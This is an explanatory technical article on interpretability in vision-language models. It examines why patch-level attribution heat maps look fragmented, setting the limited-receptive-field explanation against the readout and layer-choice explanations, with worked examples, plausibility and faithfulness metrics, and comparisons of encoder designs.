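# Why patch-level attribution maps in vision-language models are fragmented, and what receptive fields have to do with it

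## What is a patch-level attribution map, and how is its quality measured?

A patch-level attribution map shows which parts of an image support a word that a vision-language model has produced. Vision-language models take in both images and text. Some, such as CLIP, are contrastive encoders, which turn an image and a caption into vectors and score how well the two match. Others, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, are generative and write text about an image, one word or word piece at a time. Both kinds first cut the image into small squares called patches. An attribution map scores each patch for one chosen word, called the target token, and software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the image.

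People use these maps to check whether a model relied on the right part of an image. If a model captions a photo "a cat on a sofa", the map for "cat" should highlight the cat. If it highlights the sofa instead, the model may have guessed "cat" from the sofa. The maps are often fragmented, with gaps inside the object and bright spots far away from it. The cause is disputed, and Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) have given two explanations in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*. In September 2025 they attributed fragmentation to the limited receptive field of each patch, meaning the area of the image that influences the patch's vector. By August 2026 their revised paper argued that patches carry context from well beyond their own borders, and that fragmentation comes from reading them out one at a time.

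### From photograph to next word

LLaVA-1.5 has among the simplest designs of these models, and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes how it processes an image. The software pads the cat photo to a square and resizes it to 336 pixels a side. The vision encoder, a CLIP model, cuts the square into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between them. A small two-layer network, the connector, then translates each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has one visual token per patch, so its token grid (the arrangement that ties each visual token to a cell of the image) is also 24 by 24.

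InternVL-3.5 compresses the image more. It works on tiles of 448 pixels a side, which at 14 pixels per patch gives 32 by 32 patches. Before the connector, a step called pixel shuffle merges each two-by-two block of patches into one. This reduces 1,024 patches to 256 visual tokens in a 16-by-16 grid, with each token covering a square 28 pixels wide. A large photo yields several tiles plus a shrunken copy of the whole picture. With the six tiles that Schaumlöffel and colleagues allow, that comes to 1,792 visual tokens, and the cat appears on two different grids.

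A token's patch coverage is the square of the image it is cut from. The area that influences the token is different, because the encoder's layers have mixed information across patches.

The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the prompt as one long sequence. Layer by layer it updates a vector at every position. To choose the next word it takes the final vector at the last position, $h_t$, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary:

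$$P(\text{next word}) = \text{softmax}(W_U h_t)$$

The product is a list of raw scores, called logits, one for each vocabulary entry. The softmax turns them into probabilities. The model adds the chosen word to the sequence and repeats the step.

### Four ways to score a patch

Gradient-based methods measure how much the target word's score would change if a patch changed slightly. They run the model once, then work backwards through the layers to compute this rate of change for each patch. The simplest version, described in the 13-method benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), uses the absolute value of the gradient as the map. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the image and uses the averages to weight the channels of a late layer. Raw gradients are noisy in deep networks. Shen (2025) writes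 in *GLIMPSE* that they fluctuate from layer to layer and produce speckled heat maps. Shen adds that in multimodal models the signal may also fade or oscillate on its way back through the layers, which fragments the map.

Attribution maps can also be built from attention weights. In every layer, each position gathers information from other positions, and the weights record how much it takes from each. Averaging the weights that run from the word being generated to the visual tokens gives a map with little extra computation. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that the averaged maps of LLaVA-1.5 were sparse and noisy, although a handful of individual attention heads (the parallel units that compute these weights) repeatedly located the right object. Attention rollout tries to follow information through the whole network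 by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers, but Shen notes that this amplifies noise in deep models. Attention weights also measure only the share of information that moves between two positions, not whether that information is relevant to the target word. Hybrid methods try to fix this by multiplying each weight by its gradient for the target word and keeping the positive part.

Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and run the model again. If the probability of "cat" drops sharply when a region is hidden, that region mattered. *PhaseWin* (2026) does this for captions from Qwen2.5-VL. It divides each image into 64 superpixels, which are irregular regions that follow the edges in the picture. It then searches for the regions that best preserve the probability of chosen caption words, keeping the text before those words fixed. Perturbation is the most direct test of what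 the output depends on, but it also requires the most computation. Hiding LLaVA's patches one by one would take 576 runs of the model and would still ignore combinations of patches.

The logit lens is the method behind most of the maps in the fragmentation dispute. It borrows the step that the model uses to choose words and applies it to the image. For visual token $i$ with internal vector $z_i$, and a target word at vocabulary entry $k$, Liang and colleagues write the score as

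$$a_i = [W_U z_i]_k$$

To score a visual token, the method multiplies the token's vector by the vocabulary matrix and keeps only the entry for the target word. It does this for all 576 tokens and puts the scores back on the grid to form the map. This requires no backward pass or extra runs.

This calculation has an older name, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM applied a classifier's weights to each location of an image classifier's last layer, and here the classes are the words of the vocabulary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, use "CAM" for the plain logit readout with negative scores set to zero. They also point out that Grad-CAM becomes identical to it in these models, because the gradient of a word's score is that word's row of the matrix.

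The map shows where the visual vectors point towards "cat", but the model may have drawn on other positions when it produced the word. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes the map as the direct contribution of visual tokens to the generated word, which is more than the formula supports. The formula contains the vector at the patch's own position and nothing from the position where the model produced the word. Language models of this type also let each position draw only on earlier ones. Because the visual tokens come before the answer, their vectors stay the same whatever the model goes on to write, and only the row of $W_U$ changes from one word's map to the next.

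### A small example

Suppose the vectors had three numbers instead of thousands, and the row for "cat" in the vocabulary matrix were (2, −1, 1). A visual token on the cat's back has the vector (3, 1, 3), so its score is 6 − 1 + 3 = 8. A token in the middle of the cat has the vector (1, 2, 1) and scores 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. A token on a blank piece of wall has the vector (4, 1, 1) and scores 8 − 1 + 1 = 8. On a grid of five by five, with the cat filling the three-by-three block at the lower left, the whole map might be:

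```
Map A
0  1  0  0  8
1  0  1  0  1
7  8  6  1  0
8  1  7  0  1
6  7  8  1  0
```

The 1 in the middle of the block is a hole among high scores, and the 8 at the top right is a stray peak among low ones. The readout applies the formula to each cell separately, without using its neighbours.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A map can be good in two senses. It is plausible if it matches what a person would mark, such as the outline of the cat, and faithful if it predicts how the model's output changes when the image changes. A faithful map can be implausible. For example, if the model inferred the cat from the sofa, a faithful map would highlight the sofa, even though a person would mark the cat.

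Li and colleagues measure plausibility, and their scores have become the standard in this subfield. The first, Obj-IoU, covers words that name objects. Otsu's method, which automatically finds the threshold that best separates values into two groups, splits the cells of the word's map into "on" and "off". The score is the intersection over union of the "on" cells and a mask of the object, which is the number of cells in both divided by the number in either. Map A has nine high cells, eight of them on the cat. The cat has nine cells, so the union is ten and the score is 0.80.

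Func-IoU covers words such as "the", "and" or "which", whose maps ought to be empty according to Li and colleagues. It averages the thresholds of the nouns in the same image and counts how much of the function word's map stays below that level. The definition looks like an intersection over union, but because the correct answer is "background everywhere", it reduces to the share of cells below the threshold. If 5 of 25 cells for "the" exceed it, the score is 0.80 again. F1-IoU combines the two as a harmonic mean:

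$$\text{F1-IoU} = \frac{2 \times \text{Obj-IoU} \times \text{Func-IoU}}{\text{Obj-IoU} + \text{Func-IoU}}$$

These definitions involve several choices. When the model splits an object's name into several pieces, the score uses only the best piece, which is generous. This makes little difference, since the F1-IoU of Li and colleagues' Token Activation Map on one model fell only from 39.10 to 38.55 when Liang and colleagues rescored it with the average across pieces. For the threshold, *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) replaces Otsu's method with the mean of the map and calls the result Mean-IoU, because the two scores are not interchangeable. The assumption that function words should have empty maps is also open to challenge. Shen observes that such words can be decisive for what a model writes next, and that their maps are often clean and meaningful.

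An IoU score also doesn't show how a map fails. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) compared token activation maps with masks from SAM 3, a segmentation model. When the two didn't match, the map was usually a loose blob extending well beyond the object. This is nearly the opposite of speckle, but both lower IoU.

Faithfulness tests change the image. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring cells first and records how far the probability of the target word falls. An insertion test starts from a degraded image and restores those cells first. Li and colleagues rejected both tests for generative models. They argue that the model writes a different sentence when part of the image is hidden, so the target word may not appear, leaving nothing to compare. They also object to the amount of computation the tests require.

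Liang and colleagues get around the vanishing word by never letting the model rewrite its sentence. They hold the original text fixed and ask only how probable the target word is at its old place. Let $s(I)$ be the logarithm of that probability for image $I$, $M_q$ a mask over the top fraction $q$ of pixels, and $B$ the reference image that supplies the replacement pixels. Then

$$\text{deletion}(q) = s(I) - s\big((1-M_q)\odot I + M_q \odot B\big)$$

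$$\text{insertion}(q) = s\big(M_q \odot I + (1-M_q)\odot B\big) - s(B)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Higher is better for both, and a deletion score of 1 means that the word has become about 2.7 times less probable. This answers the objection about changing text. The cost remains, as does an older worry that a half-erased photograph resembles nothing the model met in training. Liang and colleagues respond to that worry by stressing small budgets, 10 to 30 per cent of the image.

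### The starting position

Li and colleagues ran the established methods on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small generative model, using 5,000 images from COCO Caption. This dataset contains everyday photographs with captions and hand-drawn object masks. The model wrote a one-sentence caption for each image, and each method then produced a map for every word in the caption.

| Method | Source of the scores | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
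|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (plain logit readout) | vocabulary matrix | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | gradients | 19.52 | 62.83 | 29.78 |
| Layer-CAM | gradients | 11.43 | 84.88 | 20.15 |
| Raw attention | attention weights | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Attention rollout | attention weights | 5.74 | 96.50 | 10.83 |

These scores are low. Even the plain logit readout, the best in the table, overlaps with the object by only about a fifth, and it highlights about half of the cells for words like "the". Other models do no better overall. Liang and colleagues report F1-IoU scores for the same readout on COCO Caption ranging from 16.90 (InternVL3.5-2B) to 33.43 (LLaVA-1.5-13B).

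In the table, attention rollout scores 96.50 on Func-IoU but only 5.74 on Obj-IoU because it leaves very few cells switched on, whatever the word. For "the", the desired map is all background, so a nearly empty map scores well. The same map scores badly for "cat", even if its few bright cells are in the right place. If a cat covers 100 cells and the map lights six, all of them on the cat, the overlap is 6 per cent, roughly rollout's average. The low Obj-IoU therefore doesn't show that the bright cells are misplaced, though Li and colleagues also describe the attention maps as scattered.

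This is also why the combined score is a harmonic mean. A plain average would give CAM 36.6 and rollout 51.1, putting rollout ahead of the Token Activation Map, which would get 47.9. A completely blank map would get 50 with a plain average, but it gets zero with the harmonic mean. LLaVA-CAM, a variant that Liang and colleagues tested on the same images, fails in the opposite way. It covers more of the object (24.78) but lights up about 60 per cent of the cells for function words.

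### Measuring the fragments themselves

None of these scores measures fragmentation. Take the 25 numbers of Map A and swap two pairs. The middle of the cat trades places with one of its corners, and the stray peak trades places with a cell just beside the cat:

```
Map B
0  1  0  0  0
1  0  1  0  1
1  8  6  1  0
8  7  7  8  1
6  7  8  1  0
```

Map B is one solid block of nine high-scoring cells, eight of them on the cat, so its Obj-IoU is again 0.80. Any measure of how concentrated the scores are in a few cells also gives the same value as before, because only the positions of the scores have changed. Deletion and insertion depend on how the cells are ranked, so a scattered map can score well if its top-ranked cells affect the model's output.

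Li and colleagues liken the noise to salt-and-pepper noise, the isolated white and black dots in a corrupted photograph, and observe that it usually comes in clusters of one to five tokens. On LLaVA's grid, a cluster of five covers less than 1 per cent of the image. They suggest that the dots are so visible partly because the maps have a higher resolution. Older image classifiers produced maps of about 7 by 7 cells, whereas a generative model may produce 36 by 36, which leaves far more room for scatter. To reduce the noise, they use a filter that ranks the scores in each three-by-three window and favours the middle ones. They judged this window size suitable for clusters of one to five tokens.

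Applying the filter alone to the plain readout raised Obj-IoU from 21.23 to 24.82 and lowered Func-IoU from 51.93 to 43.34, so F1-IoU rose from 30.14 to 31.57. Either the speckle accounts for little of the low score or the score barely responds to speckle, and we can't determine which from the benchmark.

Direct measures do exist, mostly in neighbouring work. Kang and colleagues count connected pieces. They switch on every cell above the map's mean, group cells that touch at a side or a corner, and compute the entropy of the group sizes:

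$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of "on" cells in group $i$. A single blob has an entropy of zero. Map B scores zero, and Map A, with a group of eight and a group of one, scores 0.35. They used the measure to pick out attention heads, and heads that often had compact maps also tended to overlap better with the object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model they tested. So compactness and plausibility do go together among attention heads. As a measure of fragmentation, though, entropy misses half of the problem. Fill the hole in Map A and the value only moves from 0.35 to 0.33, because a gap that does not cut the object in two leaves the number of pieces unchanged.

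Total variation, which adds up the differences between adjacent cells, responds to both defects. In its simplest version, the sum of absolute differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent cells, it is 107 for Map A and 87 for Map B. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) used an averaged form to compare the noise of maps for image classifiers. The paper also repeats the calculation on blurred and shrunken copies of each map to see whether the roughness is fine or coarse. It stops once the copy is smaller than 30 by 30, and a LLaVA map is already below that size before any shrinking.

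*When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure to attention in generative models in order to study hallucination. It runs a Laplacian filter, which compares each cell with its neighbours, over every layer's attention map and measures the size of the response. On questions that the model got wrong, the layer with the smoothest attention favoured the right answer in 43 per cent of cases, against 7.7 per cent for the layer with the most attention on the image. This suggests that roughness can matter for more than a map's appearance, but the study used attention maps rather than attribution maps, and the analysis covered only the model's errors.

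For image classifiers, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, adapt two noise estimators from photography and report the negative logarithm of the noise variance, so a higher score means a cleaner map. They criticise earlier work for mostly judging noise by eye. On every network, their own method scored at least 6.7 units higher than the next best, which means its noise variance was millions of times lower, but its average lead on insertion, deletion and a related test was 0.44 per cent. The size of the noise gap calls for some caution because the measure depends on scale, and dividing every score in a map by ten raises the result by two units without changing the map's pattern. Still, the results show that a method can produce much less noise than its rivals while scoring only slightly better on ranking-based tests of faithfulness.

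*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) measures the contiguity of attribution maps for video classifiers, defined as the share of selected cells that have at least one selected neighbour. Map A would score 0.89 and Map B 1.00. A control that always marks the centre of the frame, ignoring both the video and the model, also scored 1.00. It even overlapped with the annotated hands and objects slightly better than Layer-CAM did (0.32 against 0.29), because people tend to film things in the middle of the picture.

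*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) examines spatial coherence inside vision-language models, but for features that a separate network has learned to extract, not for the words of an answer. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report the number of connected pieces, total variation or contiguity in their benchmark tables. Their evidence on fragmentation consists of example heat maps and scores for IoU, which is the same for Map A and Map B.

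## How much of the image does one visual token take in?

Liang and colleagues (2025) attributed fragmentation to each patch's limited receptive field, but that term has at least three meanings. A visual token's patch coverage is its own square of the image, which in LLaVA-1.5 is 14 pixels wide and about 0.2 per cent of the image. Its reach, often called the theoretical receptive field, is every pixel that could influence the token given how the layers connect, which in LLaVA-1.5 is the whole image. Its effective receptive field is the area that measurably influences it. This area lies somewhere between the other two, and its extent can only be found by experiment.

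### Sixteen pixels or the whole image

Two papers gave answers that seem to contradict each other. Lee, Lee and Song (2021), in *Vision Transformer for Small-Size Datasets*, put the receptive field of a visual token at 16 pixels, about 30 times smaller than the 483 pixels they gave for the last features of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun (2021), in *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction*, wrote that the same kind of encoder has a global receptive field at every stage after the initial embedding.

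The 16 pixels come from a standard formula for convolutions:

$$r_{token} = r_{trans} \cdot j + (k - j)$$

Here $k$ is the patch width, $j$ is the step from one patch to the next, and $r_{trans}$ is the receptive field that the later layers add, counted in tokens. Patches don't overlap, so $k$ and $j$ are both 16. Lee and colleagues set $r_{trans}$ to 1 because the number of tokens stays the same throughout the encoder, so the receptive field is 16 + 0 = 16.

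That step is wrong if the formula is meant to describe the encoder's output, because attention mixes the tokens' contents even when their number stays constant. Ranftl and colleagues point out that every token can draw on every other token, so one layer of full attention extends the reach to the whole image. The 483 pixels for ResNet-50 are also a reach, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images in the comparison. Lee and colleagues therefore compared one network's patch coverage with another's reach, although both networks can reach the whole image.

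Lee and colleagues still had good reason to work on patch coverage, since they were concerned with how little each token contains before any mixing. They stacked the image with four copies shifted diagonally by half a patch, so each token started from a square 32 pixels wide. Together with a change to the attention layers, this raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a small classification dataset, by an average of 2.96 per cent.

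Reach has a different weakness: it ignores how much each patch contributes to a token. A token on the cat's ear has a global receptive field in Ranftl and colleagues' sense even if it takes 99.9 per cent of its content from its own patch and the rest from all the others.

### Measuring influence with gradients

The effective receptive field was invented to deal with this problem in convolutional networks. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the region of input pixels with a non-negligible impact on a unit, and measures impact by the partial derivative of the unit's output with respect to each pixel. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, turned this into a recipe for vision transformers, the type of encoder that CLIP and its successors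 use:

1. Run an image through the encoder and take the final vector of the central patch.
2. Average the numbers in that vector to get a single value, $Y$.
3. Work backwards through the network to find how much $Y$ would change if each pixel changed slightly. This gives one gradient for each colour channel of each pixel.
4. Average the gradients over the colour channels.
5. Set negative results to zero.
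6. Repeat for many images and average the maps.

As a formula, for a set of images $S$ and $C$ colour channels:

$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_c}\right)$$

Suppose a pixel near the central patch has gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 for red, green and blue. Their average is 0.2. If the same pixel averages −0.1 in a second image, the negative average becomes zero, and the pixel's mean value over the two images is 0.1.

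The averaging in the second step can hide a pixel's influence. A pixel that raises half of the token's features and lowers the other half by the same amount appears to have no influence. Averaging at the very end of the encoder adds another problem. The last operation there, LayerNorm, shifts each vector so that its numbers average zero, then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If all the gains were equal, $Y$ would be the same for every image and the map would be blank. The method works because the gains differ, but it measures influence on a fairly arbitrary mixture of features. For a logit-lens map of "cat", the token's score for "cat" would be a better target, because the pixels that affect that score may not be the ones that affect $Y$.

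*Schema Inference for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) measures the effective receptive field without gradients. It adds a small random vector to one token and checks whether the output for another token changes by more than a set threshold. The effective receptive field is the average distance from a token to the nearest one whose disturbance doesn't change its output by more than that threshold. This gives a distance instead of a map, and the distance depends on the threshold.

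### What the classifier studies found

The most influential measurements of effective receptive fields are in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), which used the absolute value of the gradient, averaged over 32 images. In ResNets, the effective receptive field grew gradually from layer to layer. In vision transformers, it was larger than in ResNets in the lower layers and became much more global about midway through the network. Even so, a bright square remained in the middle of the maps, because the token's own patch still had far more influence than any other.

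Raghu and colleagues traced that square to skip connections. A transformer layer doesn't replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it to the old vector:

$$z_{l+1} = z_l + f_l(z_l)$$

The old vector started as the token's own patch, and the addition carries it forward. When the researchers measured the update from the later attention layers before this addition, the central patch no longer dominated. So the late attention layers do collect information from the whole image, but in the second half of the network the update they add was small relative to the old vector.

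Kim, Choi and colleagues saw much the same pattern two years later. Their maps mainly highlighted the target patch. Other patches had a little influence, with near ones having more than far ones. When they replaced the trained position information with random values, near patches no longer had more influence than distant ones. After training, a larger model had a wider field than a smaller one. Untrained models of different sizes showed no difference, so the wider field is partly learned.

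Patch tokens also depend on whether the encoder was trained to classify images from a separate class token or from the average of all patch tokens. Raghu and colleagues studied both kinds of classifier. With a class token, the final vector of an interior patch was most similar to the image content at its own location. With averaging, this link was much weaker, and a single patch token could predict the image's class about as well as all of them pooled. Two encoders with almost the same architecture can therefore have very different patch tokens.

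People also read the same kind of map differently. *Vision-TTT* (2026) reports that DeiT, a standard vision transformer, achieves global coverage of the pixels. Kim, Choi and colleagues had found that DeiT's field was similar to those of other vision transformers, with the target patch standing out. Both descriptions can be true. If a LLaVA token got 40 per cent of its influence from its own patch and 60 per cent from the other 575, its own patch would count nearly 400 times as much as the average other patch, yet most of the influence would still come from outside it. "Non-negligible" has no agreed threshold, so this token's effective receptive field could be one patch or the entire image.

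A more practical test is to limit the context each patch can use. Ma, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Patch Interactions in Vision Transformer*, estimated which patches interact strongly from how much the attention between them varied across layers and heads. Most strong interactions were between nearby patches, and the distant ones usually involved background around the main object. They then retrained a classifier in which each patch could attend only to a window around its strongest partners. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.20 to 81.90 per cent with about 23 per cent of the original connections, but fell to 78.28 per cent with about 13 per cent. For classification at least, a patch needs a fair amount of context but not the whole image in every layer.

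### Encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments used image classifiers. The encoders in current vision-language models learn from captions, and many are trained further with the language model attached. Comparable gradient maps are hard to find for SigLIP 2, which Qwen3-VL uses, or InternViT, which InternVL uses, and the evidence on newer encoders is mostly indirect.

*RADIO1D* (2026) compared tokens at different positions in an image. In DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without text, tokens strongly resembled their horizontal and vertical neighbours. In SigLIP 2 this resemblance was weaker, and the features looked noisier and more fragmented even before any attribution method was applied. Three SigLIP 2 tokens, at the same positions in every image, acted as summaries of the whole picture, so they clearly contain much more than their own patches.

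For the remaining tokens, similarity is a poor measure of receptive field size. Two neighbouring patches of blank wall will have similar vectors even if no information passes between them. Two tokens that draw on the whole image can still differ, because each keeps its own content.

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) presents a system that recreates scenes from an encoder's tokens, and compares a version using DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with one using CLIP. A single DINOv2 token seemed to encode more information than a single CLIP token. The paper describes the DINOv2 token as holding both local detail and relationships to nearby regions. This fits with a wider effective receptive field for DINOv2, but the CLIP token may instead be worse at preserving the detail of its own patch.

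### Tiles and windows

In some vision-language models, even a token's reach within the encoder is smaller than the image. InternVL cuts a photo into as many as 12 tiles, and *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) notes that it chooses the layout by matching the photo's shape, using the pixel count only to break ties. The encoder processes each tile as a separate image. If a tile edge runs through the cat, neighbouring patches on either side of the edge cannot exchange information in the encoder, although patches at opposite corners of the same tile can. The shrunken copy of the photo contains the entire cat, but that context goes into separate tokens.

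LLaVA-OneVision does something similar. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) says that it encodes a low-resolution version of the whole image along with several high-resolution crops, then joins the results. Gemma 3 normally resizes the whole image to 896 by 896 pixels. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it can also cut non-overlapping crops from large or oddly shaped images and encode each one at that size. It does this only at inference, and users can switch it off. A token can therefore take in more or less of the same photo depending on this setting.

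Qwen2.5-VL keeps the image in one piece but restricts attention inside the encoder. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that 28 of the encoder's 32 layers use windows of at most 112 by 112 pixels, or eight by eight patches. Only layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, counting from zero, use full attention. In the first seven layers, the token on the cat's ear can take in information only from its own window. In the eighth layer, it can attend to the whole image. The model later merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so one window corresponds to four by four cells on the token grid.

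Attention is more restricted for video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) examined a clip that produced 2,048 tokens. In a windowed layer, a token could attend to 64 of them, or 3.1 per cent. Attention between different groups of frames was zero in all 32 layers, including the four with full attention, which covers the whole picture at one moment but not the whole video.

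Its successor replaced this encoder with SigLIP 2, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) mentions no attention windows. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) confirms that these features use the same grid and the same number of tokens, so patch coverage doesn't change, but the effective receptive field might. If fields widen with depth in SigLIP 2 as they did in Raghu and colleagues' classifiers, features from shallower layers would make each token depend more on its own patch.

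The table compares these designs. The patch sizes for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL come from *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) and *ReLoop-UME* (2026). All sizes are measured on the resized image. For example, when LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photo from 1,344 pixels to 336, each 14-pixel patch spans 56 pixels of the original.

| Model | Patch width | Width covered by one visual token | Reach inside the encoder |
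|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14 | 14 | whole image |
| InternVL3.5 | 14 | 28 | one 448-pixel tile |
| Gemma 3 | 14 | 56 | whole image, or one crop |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 | 28 | 112-pixel window, then whole image from the eighth layer |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 16 | 32 | whole image |

### Reading order in the language model

The mixing continues after the encoder, in the language model. A logit-lens map uses the visual tokens as they leave the language model, so this mixing also contributes to their receptive field.

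In most of these language models, a causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. An image has no natural order as text does, but the model receives its tokens from left to right and top to bottom. On LLaVA's 24-by-24 grid, the top-left token can therefore attend to no other visual token, while the bottom-right one can attend to all 575 others. A token in row 12, column 12 can attend to 275, including its neighbours above and to the left but not those below or to the right. In a tiled model with a causal mask, later tiles can attend to earlier ones, but not the reverse.

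The mask doesn't remove context that the encoder has already added. LLaVA's top-left token still contains whatever information CLIP's layers added from the rest of the image, but it can't receive any more from those patches in the language model.

Whether this matters depends on how much mixing the language model does. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-style models in which visual tokens received no attention updates inside the language model, although text could still attend to them. The average score on vision-centred benchmarks fell from 39.3 to 24.9 with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and from 45.0 to 40.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one. So the models use this extra mixing, though the larger one lost much less without it.

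Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, tested the effect of the causal mask by training pairs of LLaVA-style models that differed only in whether image tokens could attend to each other in both directions. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of object or surface at each patch from that patch's vector in the language model. With CLIP as the encoder, two-way attention raised accuracy for the first patch by 14.35 percentage points, from about 62 to 76 per cent. The advantage faded quickly for later patches, and the best overall segmentation score (mean IoU) rose by only 0.42 points.

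Wu and colleagues conclude that the causal mask leaves the first few tokens with too little context and makes little difference elsewhere. Their results for SigLIP are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. With the mask, SigLIP's score peaked at 35.39 in layer 12 and then declined, whereas with two-way attention it kept rising and reached 41.26 in the last layer. This gap of nearly six points is too large for a few tokens in the top row to explain.

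Although a visual token can take in much of the image, it still seems to mostly describe the small part at its own location. When Kim, Ranjan and colleagues applied the logit lens to the language model's output, patches on a cat's tail and belly produced the words "tail" and "belly". They picked the words for their figure by hand from the top three for each token, so this example is only an illustration.

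Not every model uses a strictly causal mask. LLaVA-1.5 does, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL as treating patch vectors like any other tokens in the sequence. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 lets tokens within an image attend to each other in both directions but keeps attention causal elsewhere. It also reports that T5Gemma 2 encodes the image and prompt together with two-way attention. PaliGemma also allows two-way attention across the image and prompt.

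In those last two models, a visual token can take in text as well as pixels. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) introduces a mask designed to let image tokens attend to the question that follows them. In one example, tokens on a hamburger and a glass of water attended mainly to the word "where". With such a mask, the vector for the cat's ear and its score for "cat" can change when the user asks a different question about the same photo. With a causal mask and the image placed before the question, the vector stays the same.

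## Does a small receptive field cause the fragmentation?

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues attributed fragmented maps to patches that capture too little of their surroundings. In a photo of a bus, for example, one visual token might cover part of a wheel and another part of a window. If each token mostly represents its own square, the wheel token's vector will point towards "wheel" and the window token's towards "window", so both may score poorly for "bus" and leave gaps in its map. The same reasoning could explain bright spots outside the object, since a 14-pixel square of shop window can look just like a 14-pixel square of bus window.

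This explanation requires tokens to hold little information from outside their own squares. That lack of information must make them score higher for the names of parts than for the name of the whole object, and a token that scores higher for another word must score low for "bus".

### A token can favour "window" and still score high for "bus"

Simple arithmetic shows that the link between favouring another word and scoring low for "bus" is weak. Suppose three tokens on the bus have these logit-lens scores:

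| Visual token | "bus" | "wheel" | "window" | Highest-scoring word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 7 | 1 | 2 | bus |
| Wheel | 3 | 9 | 1 | wheel |
| Window | 8 | 1 | 9 | window |

The wheel token fits the explanation, but the window token doesn't. Its highest-scoring word is "window", yet it is the brightest of the three in the map for "bus", because the map uses only the "bus" column, where this token scores highest. Decoding a token compares all the words at one position, whereas an attribution map compares all the positions for one word. The number of tokens that decode to the right word is therefore only indirect evidence about gaps, though it helps show what the tokens contain.

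### What the tokens on an object decode to

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) counted how many of the tokens on an object decode to the name of its class in LLaVA-1.5. They applied the logit lens at every layer of the language model to 170 COCO photos, each with a large object about half as wide and a third as high as the image. In the best layer for each photo, an average of 23.7 per cent of the object's tokens decoded to the class name. A bus of that size covers roughly 12 by 8 cells on LLaVA's grid, so about 23 of its 96 tokens would decode to "bus".

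Choosing the best layer separately for each photo inflates this figure, but the strict scoring lowers it. In one of Neo and colleagues' examples, tokens on a sweater decoded to "swe", the start of the word, and to "diam" and "cross", apparently for its pattern. COCO has no sweater category and would label those cells "person", so all three would count as misses. A small receptive field explains "diam" and "cross" well, since they name details that fit into a few patches. It explains "swe" less well, because a small square of knitted fabric could equally belong to a scarf or a blanket.

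The results for a plate in *Encoded but Unused* (2026) are harder to explain with a small receptive field. Five LLaVA tokens, picked at random from inside the plate's region, were decoded at every layer. From the middle layers on, they decoded to "plate", "white" and "round". A square from the middle of a plate looks white but not round, so unless the sampled squares happened to include the rim, the tokens had taken in information about the plate's shape from elsewhere. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name ranked first even in the earliest layers of the language model, before that model had mixed much information between tokens, so the vision encoder had probably already supplied the context. These are only three objects, but they also show that a token can miss the class name because another true word about the whole object ranks higher.

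The depth at which object names appear also suggests that a small receptive field is not the main cause of the fragmentation. Neo and colleagues' best layer for decoding objects was on average 25.7 out of 33, and *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) also found meaningful words clearest at layer 25 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Tokens can keep exchanging information after that, so if lack of context were the main problem, the last layer should decode objects best. Liang and colleagues take their maps from the last layer, which is usually past the peak, so some of the gaps may come from the choice of layer.

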